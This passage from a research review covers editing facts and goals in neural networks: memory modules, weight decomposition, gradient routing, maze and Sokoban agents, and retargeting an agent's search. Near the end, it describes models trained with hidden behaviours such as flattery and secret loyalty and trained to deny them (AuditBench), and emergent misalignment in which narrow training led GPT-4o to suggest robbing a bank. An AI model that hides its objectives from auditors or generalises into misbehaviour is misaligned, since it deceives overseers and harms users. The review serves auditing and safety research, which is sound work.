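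Niu repeated the experiment with 13 experts instead of 128, so that about 3,100 facts shared each expert. Average propagation fell from 0.86 to 0.78, which was still far above the 0.13 of the loop without memory. The share of unrelated facts that changed rose from 1.5% to about 5%. Corrections therefore spread even with coarse addresses, and finer addresses mainly reduced the changes to unrelated facts.

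These results come from an artificial world with questions of at most two steps. Niu also trained a version with 124 million parameters on ordinary web text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.7, compared with 21.2 for a standard transformer of similar size, which suggests that the design makes prediction only slightly worse. Niu did not test edits in natural language.

### Changing an entry or changing the path that reads it

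An Engram entry reaches the rest of the model only through the matrices that compute the key and the value, which all entries share. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Writability and the Pathway*, compared changing the rows alone with changing both the rows and these shared matrices. They attached two new memory modules of the Engram type to GPT-2, left GPT-2's own weights fixed, and wrote in 50 invented facts, such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380". They then tested three things: the sentences themselves, questions about the same facts, and prompts about 50 other invented entities that they had not written in:

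| | Rows only | Rows and shared matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Written sentences completed correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Questions whose response contained the right answer | 5.3% | 28.7% |
| Questions about other entities that drew a written answer | 4.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentences about other entities that drew a written answer | 68.7% | 81.3% |
| Increase in perplexity on ordinary text | 0.09% | 0.34% |

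In the third and fourth rows, "written answer" means an answer that is wrong for the entity in the prompt but belongs to another written fact of the same kind.

Changing the rows was enough to reproduce every sentence, but the facts hardly carried over to questions, largely because the module selects rows by the most recent words. At the end of "Altherion was founded in the year", it looks up "the year" and "in the year". It looks up the same rows before the founding date of any other entity, so the written dates also affect what the model writes about unrelated entities. Questions end in different words, and when Gao and colleagues checked the last position of each prompt, every sentence fetched only rows they had written to, while no question fetched any of those rows.

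Changing the shared matrices alters how the model reads every row, including rows the editor never touched. When these matrices were changed, the right answer appeared more often, but written answers also appeared about as often in response to questions about other entities (intrusions). Much of the gain may therefore come from a general tendency to produce the written answers, not from retrieving the right one. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising changes to the modules' output on ordinary text. With the shared matrices included, this penalty cut the average shift in the model's predictions by more than half, but right answers and intrusions both fell to 22.0%.

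Hash collisions add to the sharing. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which gives about 2.5 billion possible pairs, while each table in this experiment has 400,000 rows. On average, about 6,300 pairs map to each row, although most of them never occur in real text.

Engram differs from Niu's networks partly in where the address comes from. Niu's router chooses an expert based on the network's internal state. After the first step, that state represents the intermediate entity, so a one-step and a two-step question can reach the same site. Engram's address comes from the wording, so an editor can find the site easily, but a different wording can miss it. The modules in GPT-2 were also new, and GPT-2 had never learned to rely on them.

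Gao and colleagues therefore also wrote to a memory that a production model had trained with. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, they tried to make a chosen token the model's top prediction for each of 132 prompts, restoring the table after every attempt. All 132 attempts succeeded, although 39 of the tokens were already the top prediction. For "The chemical symbol for gold is", the model's continuation changed from "derived from its Latin" to "Au, derived from its Latin". That prompt used 96 rows. The researchers left unchanged the 16 it shared with four control prompts, and the controls' predictions stayed exactly the same. These tests show that writes to a trained table can take effect, but not how many edits it can hold at once or whether an edit reaches new questions. The controls reveal little about other prompts, because the researchers chose which rows to edit so that those four would be protected.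 Six attempts on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with a cruder search method, produced one new top prediction and lost one that had been correct.

*Mixture-of-Memories*, by Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), stores each new fact outside the language model as a question and its answer, so adding a fact changes no weights. When a question arrives, the system finds the stored question most similar to it in wording and internal representation. A small classifier then estimates whether the stored answer is right, partly from how much closer the best match is than the second best. If the classifier accepts the answer, the system mixes it into the model's predictions with a weight of 0.8, so the most probable output is always an exact copy of the stored answer.

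Every fact in such a store has a site, and the editor can change one fact without changing the others. But the stored answer enters only at the output, so the model can't use it as an intermediate step. If the store contained Ann's new employer, the system could name the employer, but the city would still have to come from the old weights or a separate entry. Lu and colleagues also had to keep the store out of the component that learns how much to rely on each of the system's other memories, because the store may be empty during training and the component would then learn not to use it.

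### Splitting trained weights into separate parts

An editor may need to change a model that has no added memory. Parameter decomposition looks for separable parts in its existing weights. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of outer products:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + UₙVₙᵀ

Each part responds to one input direction, V, and writes to one output direction, U, like a stored association with V as the key and U as the value. A matrix has infinitely many such splits, and most are useless for editing the network. So the method searches for a split where each input needs as few parts as possible and removing any combination of the other parts leaves the output unchanged. An auxiliary network learns to predict which parts each input needs.

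*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applied this to a whole language model, whereas earlier work had mostly used toy networks. Its main addition was an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded parts, so a part can't count as unneeded just because random tests missed its effect. The model was tiny, with four layers and 28 million parameters excluding token vectors, and the decomposition produced almost 10,000 parts.

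In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduced the computation required by decomposing only the parts of the weights that the network uses on a chosen set of inputs. The method leaves the rest of each matrix as a single undivided remainder. During training, it removes varying amounts of this remainder on the chosen inputs, so the separate parts must account for the output on their own. On ordinary text, it keeps the remainder in place and penalises unnecessary activity in the separate parts.

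The clearest test of the method used two lines of Python that programmers almost always write the same way, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, the method found 248 parts that matter for completing "import numpy as" or "import pandas as". Some served only one of the two lines. Removing those specific parts made the model unable to complete the lines but barely changed its predictions on other text.

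Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the outputs of two pairs of parts and left their inputs unchanged. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", even in the middle of realistic code. Its other predictions barely changed, even where it would have written "np" or "pd" for other reasons. They tried this on only two pairs, both picked beforehand, so they did not choose a success from among many failures. The method had never trained on such swaps, so the result is good evidence that the parts work as keys and values inside the model.

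ROME showed that a new association can be written into a chosen matrix, but not where the old one was stored. The numpy experiment found and changed weights that the model itself had used for the association. The remainder was essential to this. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model using only the two prompts, the parts reproduced the right completions, but removing any one of them badly damaged the model's performance on other text.

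Broader knowledge was harder to isolate. The targeted method needed about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition to find what a four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. It found 1,638 parts, and a model made of these alone predicted CSS fairly well and little else. But many of the parts were also used for other text, so deleting all of them would have harmed the model generally. Vigouroux and Sharkey could remove only those that rarely responded outside CSS, including one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

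They call the numpy lines a relatively easy target because each is a short fixed phrase. The phrases also have no implications that an edit would need to update, so the experiment does not test whether edits propagate. Networks sometimes perform one task through several redundant mechanisms, and the method may find one and leave the others in the remainder. An editor who removed only the parts it found could therefore leave the knowledge in the network.

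### Training with few connections

Another option is to train a network so that its weights are easier to separate. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. When each neuron has few connections, training can't easily spread a concept over the whole network.

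They tested the models on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it while every other unit was held at its average activity. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only a task's circuit from the full network severely impaired performance on that task.

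One task required the model to track whether a program variable was a set or a string. If a program starts with "current = set()", a later line that adds something to the variable should use ".add", whereas after 'current = ""' it should use "+=". One attention head copies the name "current" to the position of "set()" or the empty string. A later head uses the name as both query and key to find that position, and copies the type to where the model needs it. This is the name-matching arrangement of *Assign and Add*, but here the researchers could identify the individual channels that carry it, four for queries and keys and three for values. But these channels have about 100 connections to the rest of the network, so changing them could still affect other tasks.

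A second example shows that a variable can be stored at a clear site and still have an unreliable value. To close a nested list, the model must track how many brackets are open. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and writes the result to a single channel of the residual stream. Because the signal is averaged over more tokens as the list grows, the stored depth shrinks. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

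*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models to reach the frontier. Even in small sparse models, some concepts remained spread over several units that also had other functions. A sparse model might still help with editing an ordinary one by showing where to make changes. In preliminary tests, they trained a sparse model together with translators between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became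 much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Gradient routing lets developers choose before training where a network should learn something. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should change. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies these gradients by masks, usually made of ones and zeros, that depend on the example. If the mask for biology articles is zero outside a reserved region, those articles can change only the weights in that region. Deleting the region after training should then remove the network's knowledge of biology.

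Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and tested it with imperfect labels. They reserved some attention heads and hidden units in every layer. Text labelled as biology ran through the whole network but changed only the reserved weights. They switched the reserved weights off for text that was clearly about something else, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Text with an uncertain label could change all the weights.

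Much of the learning from that third category still went to the reserved region, even though an unlabelled biology article could teach biology to the general weights. Shilov and colleagues examined this in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the knowledge to confine. Unlabelled Spanish text mainly produced gradients in the weights reserved for Spanish, probably because those weights were already handling Spanish and so were the ones to improve. Some Spanish still leaked into the general weights, but the rate of leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Removing labelled Spanish from the training data instead became ineffective much faster as more of the Spanish went unlabelled.

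In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, deleting the region reserved for biology reduced biology knowledge more than leaving biology articles out of training did, at equal performance on other subjects. However, the model needed about 6% more computation to learn general knowledge. To check whether biology survived in the general weights, Shilov and colleagues retrained the model on biology. It needed 92 million tokens to match a model that had never lost the subject, as did a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. After RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model, 13 million tokens were enough. Deleting the region had therefore removed most of what could have made relearning quick, whereas RMU had left much of it in place.

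Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable modules in one network. They added small feed-forward modules beside the main one in each layer, and each layer outputs the sum of the modules that are on. One model, with 800 million parameters, had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could train this network once and offer different users different combinations of modules, instead of training five separate models.

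Roland and colleagues deliberately allowed some leakage. Text from a special subject always updated that subject's module, and half the time it also updated the shared weights. More sharing makes the model better at the subject but the module less separate. The researchers scored performance by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match it. In a test with children's stories, the network averaged 0.95 on topics whose module was on, matching an ordinary model after 95% of its training. It still scored 0.61 on one topic whose module was off.

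A model that had never seen those stories scored 0.65, so most of the ability left after removal must come from what all children's stories have in common. A site can contain only what is specific to a subject, and the general knowledge that supports it will stay elsewhere. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching modules off gave results close to those of leaving the data out, and with both methods larger models lost more of the removed ability. The models with modules switched off also resisted relearning about as well as models trained without the data, although this test retrained them on only about half a million tokens.

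Gradient routing thus lets an editor switch a whole subject on or off, but it doesn't give each fact its own address. The module for virology is still an associative memory, and correcting one statement inside it would raise the same problems as editing ordinary weights. The method also requires someone to decide before training which subjects to separate.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same technique to behaviour in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. The model gets two small sets of extra weights, one to keep and one to discard. When a detector flags an unintended behaviour, the update goes only to the weights to discard, at twice its normal size so that the total pressure to learn stays the same. The developer then runs the model without the weights to discard.

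## Where trained agents hold their goals

An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions, such as moves through a maze. An agent's "goal" can mean two things. The *target* is what the agent is currently heading for, such as a piece of cheese in the lower left corner. The *objective* is what makes the cheese a target, such as a tendency to go to cheese wherever it is. The target changes from maze to maze, so the network has to hold it in its activations. An objective acquired in training comes from the weights, although it may also leave a trace in the activations.

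Editing the target should send the agent to another square in the current maze, while editing the objective should make it seek something other than cheese in every maze. A single changed route isn't enough to tell which was edited, because an agent that walks to an empty square may be acting as if the cheese were there.

### An agent that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that other researchers had trained to find cheese in random mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top right earned much the same reward. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent competently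 pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge at a fork. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, and a regression on three distances raised this to 82.4%. One of these, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, improved predictions even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. Cheese that is close in a straight line therefore seems to attract the agent even when the path to it is long. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

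The agent is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every location in an image. Its activations form a stack of maps, called channels, and each cell of a channel corresponds to one part of the maze. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 cells, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that are active where the cheese is.

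They tested these channels with interchange interventions at the fork in 200 mazes. Swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the agent's most likely move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels thus affect behaviour mainly by carrying the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

Mini and colleagues then wrote to a channel by hand. They set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5, and the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. To measure this, they took the probability of each move on the direct path to a square and computed the geometric mean:

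path probability = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average per-move probability over all squares was 0.647 with only channel 55 edited and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. This difference compounds along a path, because the agent has to get every move right to walk straight to a square. Over ten steps, 0.647 per move gives a 1.3% chance of doing so, and 0.695 gives 2.6%.

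Placing real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so the network must also get the cheese's position through channels that Mini and colleagues did not find. The edits were least effective for squares far from the route to the top right corner.

These experiments found where the agent stores its target. After an edit, the agent behaved as though the cheese had moved, but its habits stayed the same. For example, when the inserted activations represented cheese far from the top right, the agent ignored it, just as it often ignores real cheese there.

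Another experiment comes closer to the objective. Mini and colleagues subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. If the vector set how strongly cheese attracts the agent, adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more, but it did not. A similar vector for the top right corner also worked in only one direction. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. The agent's preference between the cheese and the corner is presumably stored in the weights of later layers, which the study did not analyse.

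### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and good play requires looking ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent trained on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes. Its network carries a state forward from move to move and runs its three layers three times before each move. The agent's designers gave it no planning procedure and no model of the game.

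Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the 32 activations at each square. One probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square. Both did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five moves before starting, which gave it more time to compute.

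To check that the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to a solution. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with edits that used random vectors:

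| Edited layer | Agent's own route | Random vectors | Route of a box | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The edits redirected the agent in most cases, but Bush and colleagues had to repeat the "never" edit at every move. The agent keeps revising its plan, so without the repetition it might have restored the short route. The edits did not change the target or the objective. The agent still pushed every box onto a marked square, but by a worse route.

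Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plans of a similar agent back to the weights that build them. They could read the plan without probes because many individual channels stand for a direction, and high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will move that way from there. Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

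The network stores its plan in something close to addressable memory, with a channel and a square as the address of each planned move. Some channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later ones, so the network can store two directions for a square that two boxes will cross at different times. When Taufeeque and colleagues rewrote the channels for boxes, the agent's next move changed as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the channels that track the agent's own path, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the probes also putting weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

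The network builds a plan in several steps:

1. Kernels that respond to the image activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the marked squares.
2. Other kernels extend these beginnings a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares.
3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the more active one suppresses the other.

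The training objective included a penalty of 0.1 points per move, and the agent does prefer short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't record a route's length, so the agent isn't comparing stored values that are lower for longer routes. TheShorter route wins because paths grow at a limited speed, so it connects the box to the marked square first and then suppresses the longer one.

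The preference for short routes is therefore a by-product of how the kernels extend paths, and no activation holds it that could be overwritten. Taufeeque and colleagues could still change the behaviour because they understood the mechanism. They made the agent take the longer of two paths, and by multiplying the path-extending kernels by 1.4 they got it to solve a 40 × 40 level after training only on 10 × 10 boards. The larger objective of getting boxes onto marked squares seems to be built in similarly, through the kernels that start a path at each marked square.

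Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as a mesa-optimiser, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. The evidence that the agent runs a search is strong because it comes from both the weights and interventions, and because the main components also appeared in four other networks that they trained independently. But a mesa-optimiser need not store its objective separately from its search, and in this agent at least the preference for short routes is part of the search itself.

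### Rewriting the objective of a toy agent

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find and change an agent's objective directly. The attempt was inspired by a proposal to locate a system's search process and aim it at something else. The agent is a transformer with about five million parameters, trained for a billion steps to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft where players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters.

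The study first used linear probes on the agent's activations to predict which of several goals it was pursuing. These probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the state of the game, because a player's surroundings and possessions often make the best next step obvious. The accuracy of the activation probes was therefore no evidence that the agent represents a goal. Adding their vectors to the activations also did not make the agent pursue a different goal.

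Editing the weights worked better. The study trained the agent further with a changed reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalising changes to the weights. The study then copied the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained agent's score on the new task. Other versions of the agent learned to make torches or build bridges across water.

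This edit does change the agent's objective, because the agent pursues the new aim in game after game. But like ROME edits to facts, it only shows where someone can write a new tendency, which may not be where the agent stores its old ones. The penalty also encouraged training to change as little as possible, so the small number of changed weights is partly a product of the method.

*Searching for Goals* interprets the copied weights as strengthening reflexes, such as approaching a cow when one is nearby. It found no general planner that someone editing the weights could direct toward any goal they chose. Each set of weights served one aim, usually something the agent already had reason to do in the ordinary game. If an agent consists largely of such reflexes, its objective is spread over all of them rather than stored in one place.

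### A language model in a grid world

An agent built on a language model receives its target, and much of its objective, in the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. The prompt showed the grid with one symbol per cell and included the instruction to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. The model wrote out some reasoning, then gave one move.

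Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the activations at the last few tokens of the prompt. On 11 × 11 grids, a nonlinear probe (a small neural network) identified 75.7% of the cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe identified the goal's cell in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the grid, but it often marked neighbouring cells as the goal too. Its top prediction for the goal was less than two steps from the true position on average, even on the largest grids.

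After the model had reasoned, decoding accuracy fell from 75% to 60% for the map and rose from 41.5% to 66.5% for the next move. The activations at those positions seem to shift from encoding the layout of the grid to encoding the next move.

The reconstructed maps also explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. Overall, however, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, so the probe must miss some of the information the model uses.

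To find out what controls the model's move, Arghal and colleagues paired 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was right for both. They replaced the residual stream from one grid with that from the other at layer 7, 15 or 23, at all the grid's tokens, at the changed cells only, at the end of the prompt, or at the end of the reasoning. None of the 456 single-layer swaps changed the move. Swapping all layers at once always changed it when the swap was made at the grid's tokens or just before the answer. In 144 control cases, where both grids called for the same move, the move never changed, so the swaps did not simply disrupt the model.

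At the sites where swaps across all layers worked, the activations must contain the goal's position and the model must use it. A likely explanation for the 456 failures is that this information reaches the answer by several routes. For example, the tokens near the end of the prompt might read the goal's position from the grid at layer 5 and again at layer 12. A swap at layer 7 would then change the later reading but leave the earlier copy intact, and a swap at layer 15 would come too late for both. Only a swap that covers all the layers involved would remove every copy of the old position.

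The model's reasoning contains another copy of the goal. Arghal and colleagues note that the model has usually chosen a move by the time it finishes reasoning. Swapping the last few tokens' activations at one layer leaves the rest of the reasoning available to the model.

The larger swap's success is limited evidence about location. When every layer at every grid token comes from the other grid, all later tokens read exactly what they would have read if the prompt had contained that grid. The swap amounts to changing the prompt, so it was almost bound to work. The single-layer tests also covered only three layers, and one of these, layer 23, is so near the end that changing the grid's tokens there could hardly affect the answer. A swap over a few neighbouring layers, like those in causal tracing, might find a narrower site. The evidence so far shows that the model holds its target redundantly,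 as the maze agent does, but not how many copies an editor would have to change.

None of these swaps changed the objective, but some of the behavioural tests bear on it. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in grids that had no door to unlock. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model picked it up 67.3% of the time. They suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. If so, the model's behaviour depends on both an instruction in the prompt and a habit in the weights, and moving the goal square would not change the habit. But the prompt for these tests explained how keys open doors, so it may have caused some of the attraction.

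### Whether goals have a code in the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give several reasons to doubt that a goal is something a researcher can find inside a network. Different systems can implement the same goal in entirely different ways, and one system may implement it in several ways. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. A goal can also depend on the agent's surroundings. A mouse that represents its target only as something yellow may still be looking for cheese, because cheese is the yellow thing in its world. Finally, any goal can be described more or less specifically. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger.

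To support this argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear classifiers, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clusters of points, but the clusters' positions and spreads differed between tasks. They then used another classifier to predict, from the raw weights, which task each had learned. Linear and nonlinear versions of this second classifier both performed at chance. They conclude that the weights contain no unique code for a goal.

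A classifier's weights determine everything it does, so the result can't mean that they lack the information. Anyone could run the classifier on points from both tasks and see which it separates better. If it separates both equally well, its behaviour shows no difference that a goal could explain.

A network with a hidden layer can do the same job with many different sets of weights, which could explain the failure. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit with an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, so that its output is ab times the input. If one task requires ab = 6 and the other requires ab = −6, the pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) solve the first task, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) solve the second. No linear probe that receives a and b can classify all four pairs correctly, although the sign of their product identifies the task. With many hidden units, which can also be swapped without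 changing the output, the number of equivalent arrangements is very large, and 1,000 examples are few to learn from. This explanation doesn't apply if the classifiers had no hidden layer. The result would then be puzzling, because the weights should point roughly from one cluster to the other, and that direction would usually differ between the tasks.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against feeding raw weights to a general-purpose probe. It provides little evidence about methods that follow a computation through a network, such as the one Taufeeque and colleagues used. Multiple realizability means a site found in one network may not exist in another. But the same kinds of path channels appeared in all five Sokoban networks, so networks with the same design and task don't necessarily learn unrelated solutions.

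Channel 55 of the maze agent is active where the cheese is, but only tests with new objects could show whether it responds to cheese or to anything small and yellow. Finding where an agent represents its target therefore doesn't settle how to describe its objective or what it will pursue in a new environment. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they recommend observing agents in realistic simulations instead. Still, editing the Sokoban agent's plans redirected it, whether or not its behavior counts as pursuing a goal.

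### Finding hidden behaviour in language models

Researchers can also train a known disposition into a language model and check whether others can find it. In 2025, Anthropic published an audit of a model with a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) adopted several techniques from that work and introduced 56 models for testing auditing methods more broadly. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers trained each behaviour into one LoRA adapter, trained a second adapter to stop the model from admitting to it, and combined the two by adding their weights.

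The auditor, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, sometimes with an additional tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, and needed no access to the target's internals.

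Tools that use the models' internals helped less. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. The rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

These tests measured whether the auditor could name a behaviour, which is different from finding the weights responsible. Most of the internal tools also examined activations from 50 general prompts. A secret loyalty is always in the weights, but it may not affect the activations until a conversation turns to the country in question. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the auditor often made poor use of a tool even when the tool's output contained good evidence.

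### Directions that control broad misbehaviour

Some dispositions are easier to find because they affect almost everything a model writes. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in general. For example, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model then suggested robbing a bank.

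Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after such training, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and added each one's direction to the original model's activations to see which made it misbehave. Of the ten features with the strongest effect, the most powerful was one they call the "toxic persona", which normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models. The autoencoder had learned its features from ordinary pretraining text, so the narrow training seems to have amplified something the model already contained.

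These directions come closer to holding an objective than any other site in these studies, because changing them alters behaviour across unrelated questions. But they don't specify anything for the model to achieve, and no single direction accounts for all the misbehaviour. The toxic persona direction increased recommendations to break the law but not factual errors. A direction related to sarcasm did increase factual errors. Each retrained model had its own mixture of faults, and none of the ten directions matched that mixture exactly.

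The directions are also in the activations, so a permanent correction has to change the weights. Training on only about 120 examples of secure code was enough to almost completely remove the broad misbehaviour from a model that had learned to write insecure code. The weight change that causes the misbehaviour can also be small. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Turner and colleagues experimented with adapters as small as one outer product added to a single matrix, the same form of update that ROME uses to write one fact.

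Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components that produce such a direction. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. In each version they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with what the original model's heads produced on the same text. The table shows the share of misaligned responses:

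| Training data | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 responses to each, but replacing the selected heads worked better than replacing any of the ten random sets in every version. Some misbehaviour remained, so the five heads are not its only source. They may not be where training stored it either, because the replacement outputs came from a complete run of the original model and so also removed any changes that earlier layers had passed to these heads. All three versions started from the same model, which may be why they share heads, and networks trained separately from scratch might not share them.

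Other researchers question how stable the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the internal changes went back and forth during training regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and suggests that some of the observed misbehaviour reflects quirks of the data and the tests. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer partial support for a shared internal change. They found that narrow training shifted activations in similar ways on training prompts and unrelated test questions, with moderate to high overlap. They could also use a model's activations before the training to predict how well it would behave on individual questions afterwards, so the outcome depends on the question as well as the shift.

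These findings are compatible if a direction can control misbehaviour without indicating how misaligned the model became in training. Researchers could then use the direction to suppress misbehaviour in a model they already know is misaligned, but a small shift along it would not show that an unfamiliar model is safe.

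## Whether an addressable goal would be easier to find and correct

Researchers can send a trained agent to another square or along another route by editing its activations, but they have had little success finding the objective behind such choices. Some therefore hope for systems that store their goal in one place, as a GPS navigator stores its destination. A driver can read the destination on the screen and replace it, and every later instruction changes because the route-finding program rereads that entry.

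An edit to an AI system would work this well if four things were true:

1. The system has a general search process, which can find plans for a wide range of goals.
2. That process reads its target from one place.
3. People can translate the terms in which the system represents the target, so an editor can understand the old one and write a new one.
4. Nothing else steers the system's behaviour.

Engineers designed the navigation device to meet all four conditions. In a trained network, any of them could fail. If only the last one fails, an editor could change the target, read back the new value and still see the old behaviour.

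### Retargeting the search

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the argument most clearly in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search* (2022). He assumes that advanced systems will learn a general search process and that their internal concepts will resemble human ones. He proposes finding the system's concept for the intended goal, such as what the user wants, and its search process, then rewiring that process to target the concept.

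Alignment researchers usually divide the problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that captures what people want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that goal rather than a different one that produced the same behaviour in training. Retargeting would remove the inner problem, because the editor sets the goal directly, but the outer problem would remain.

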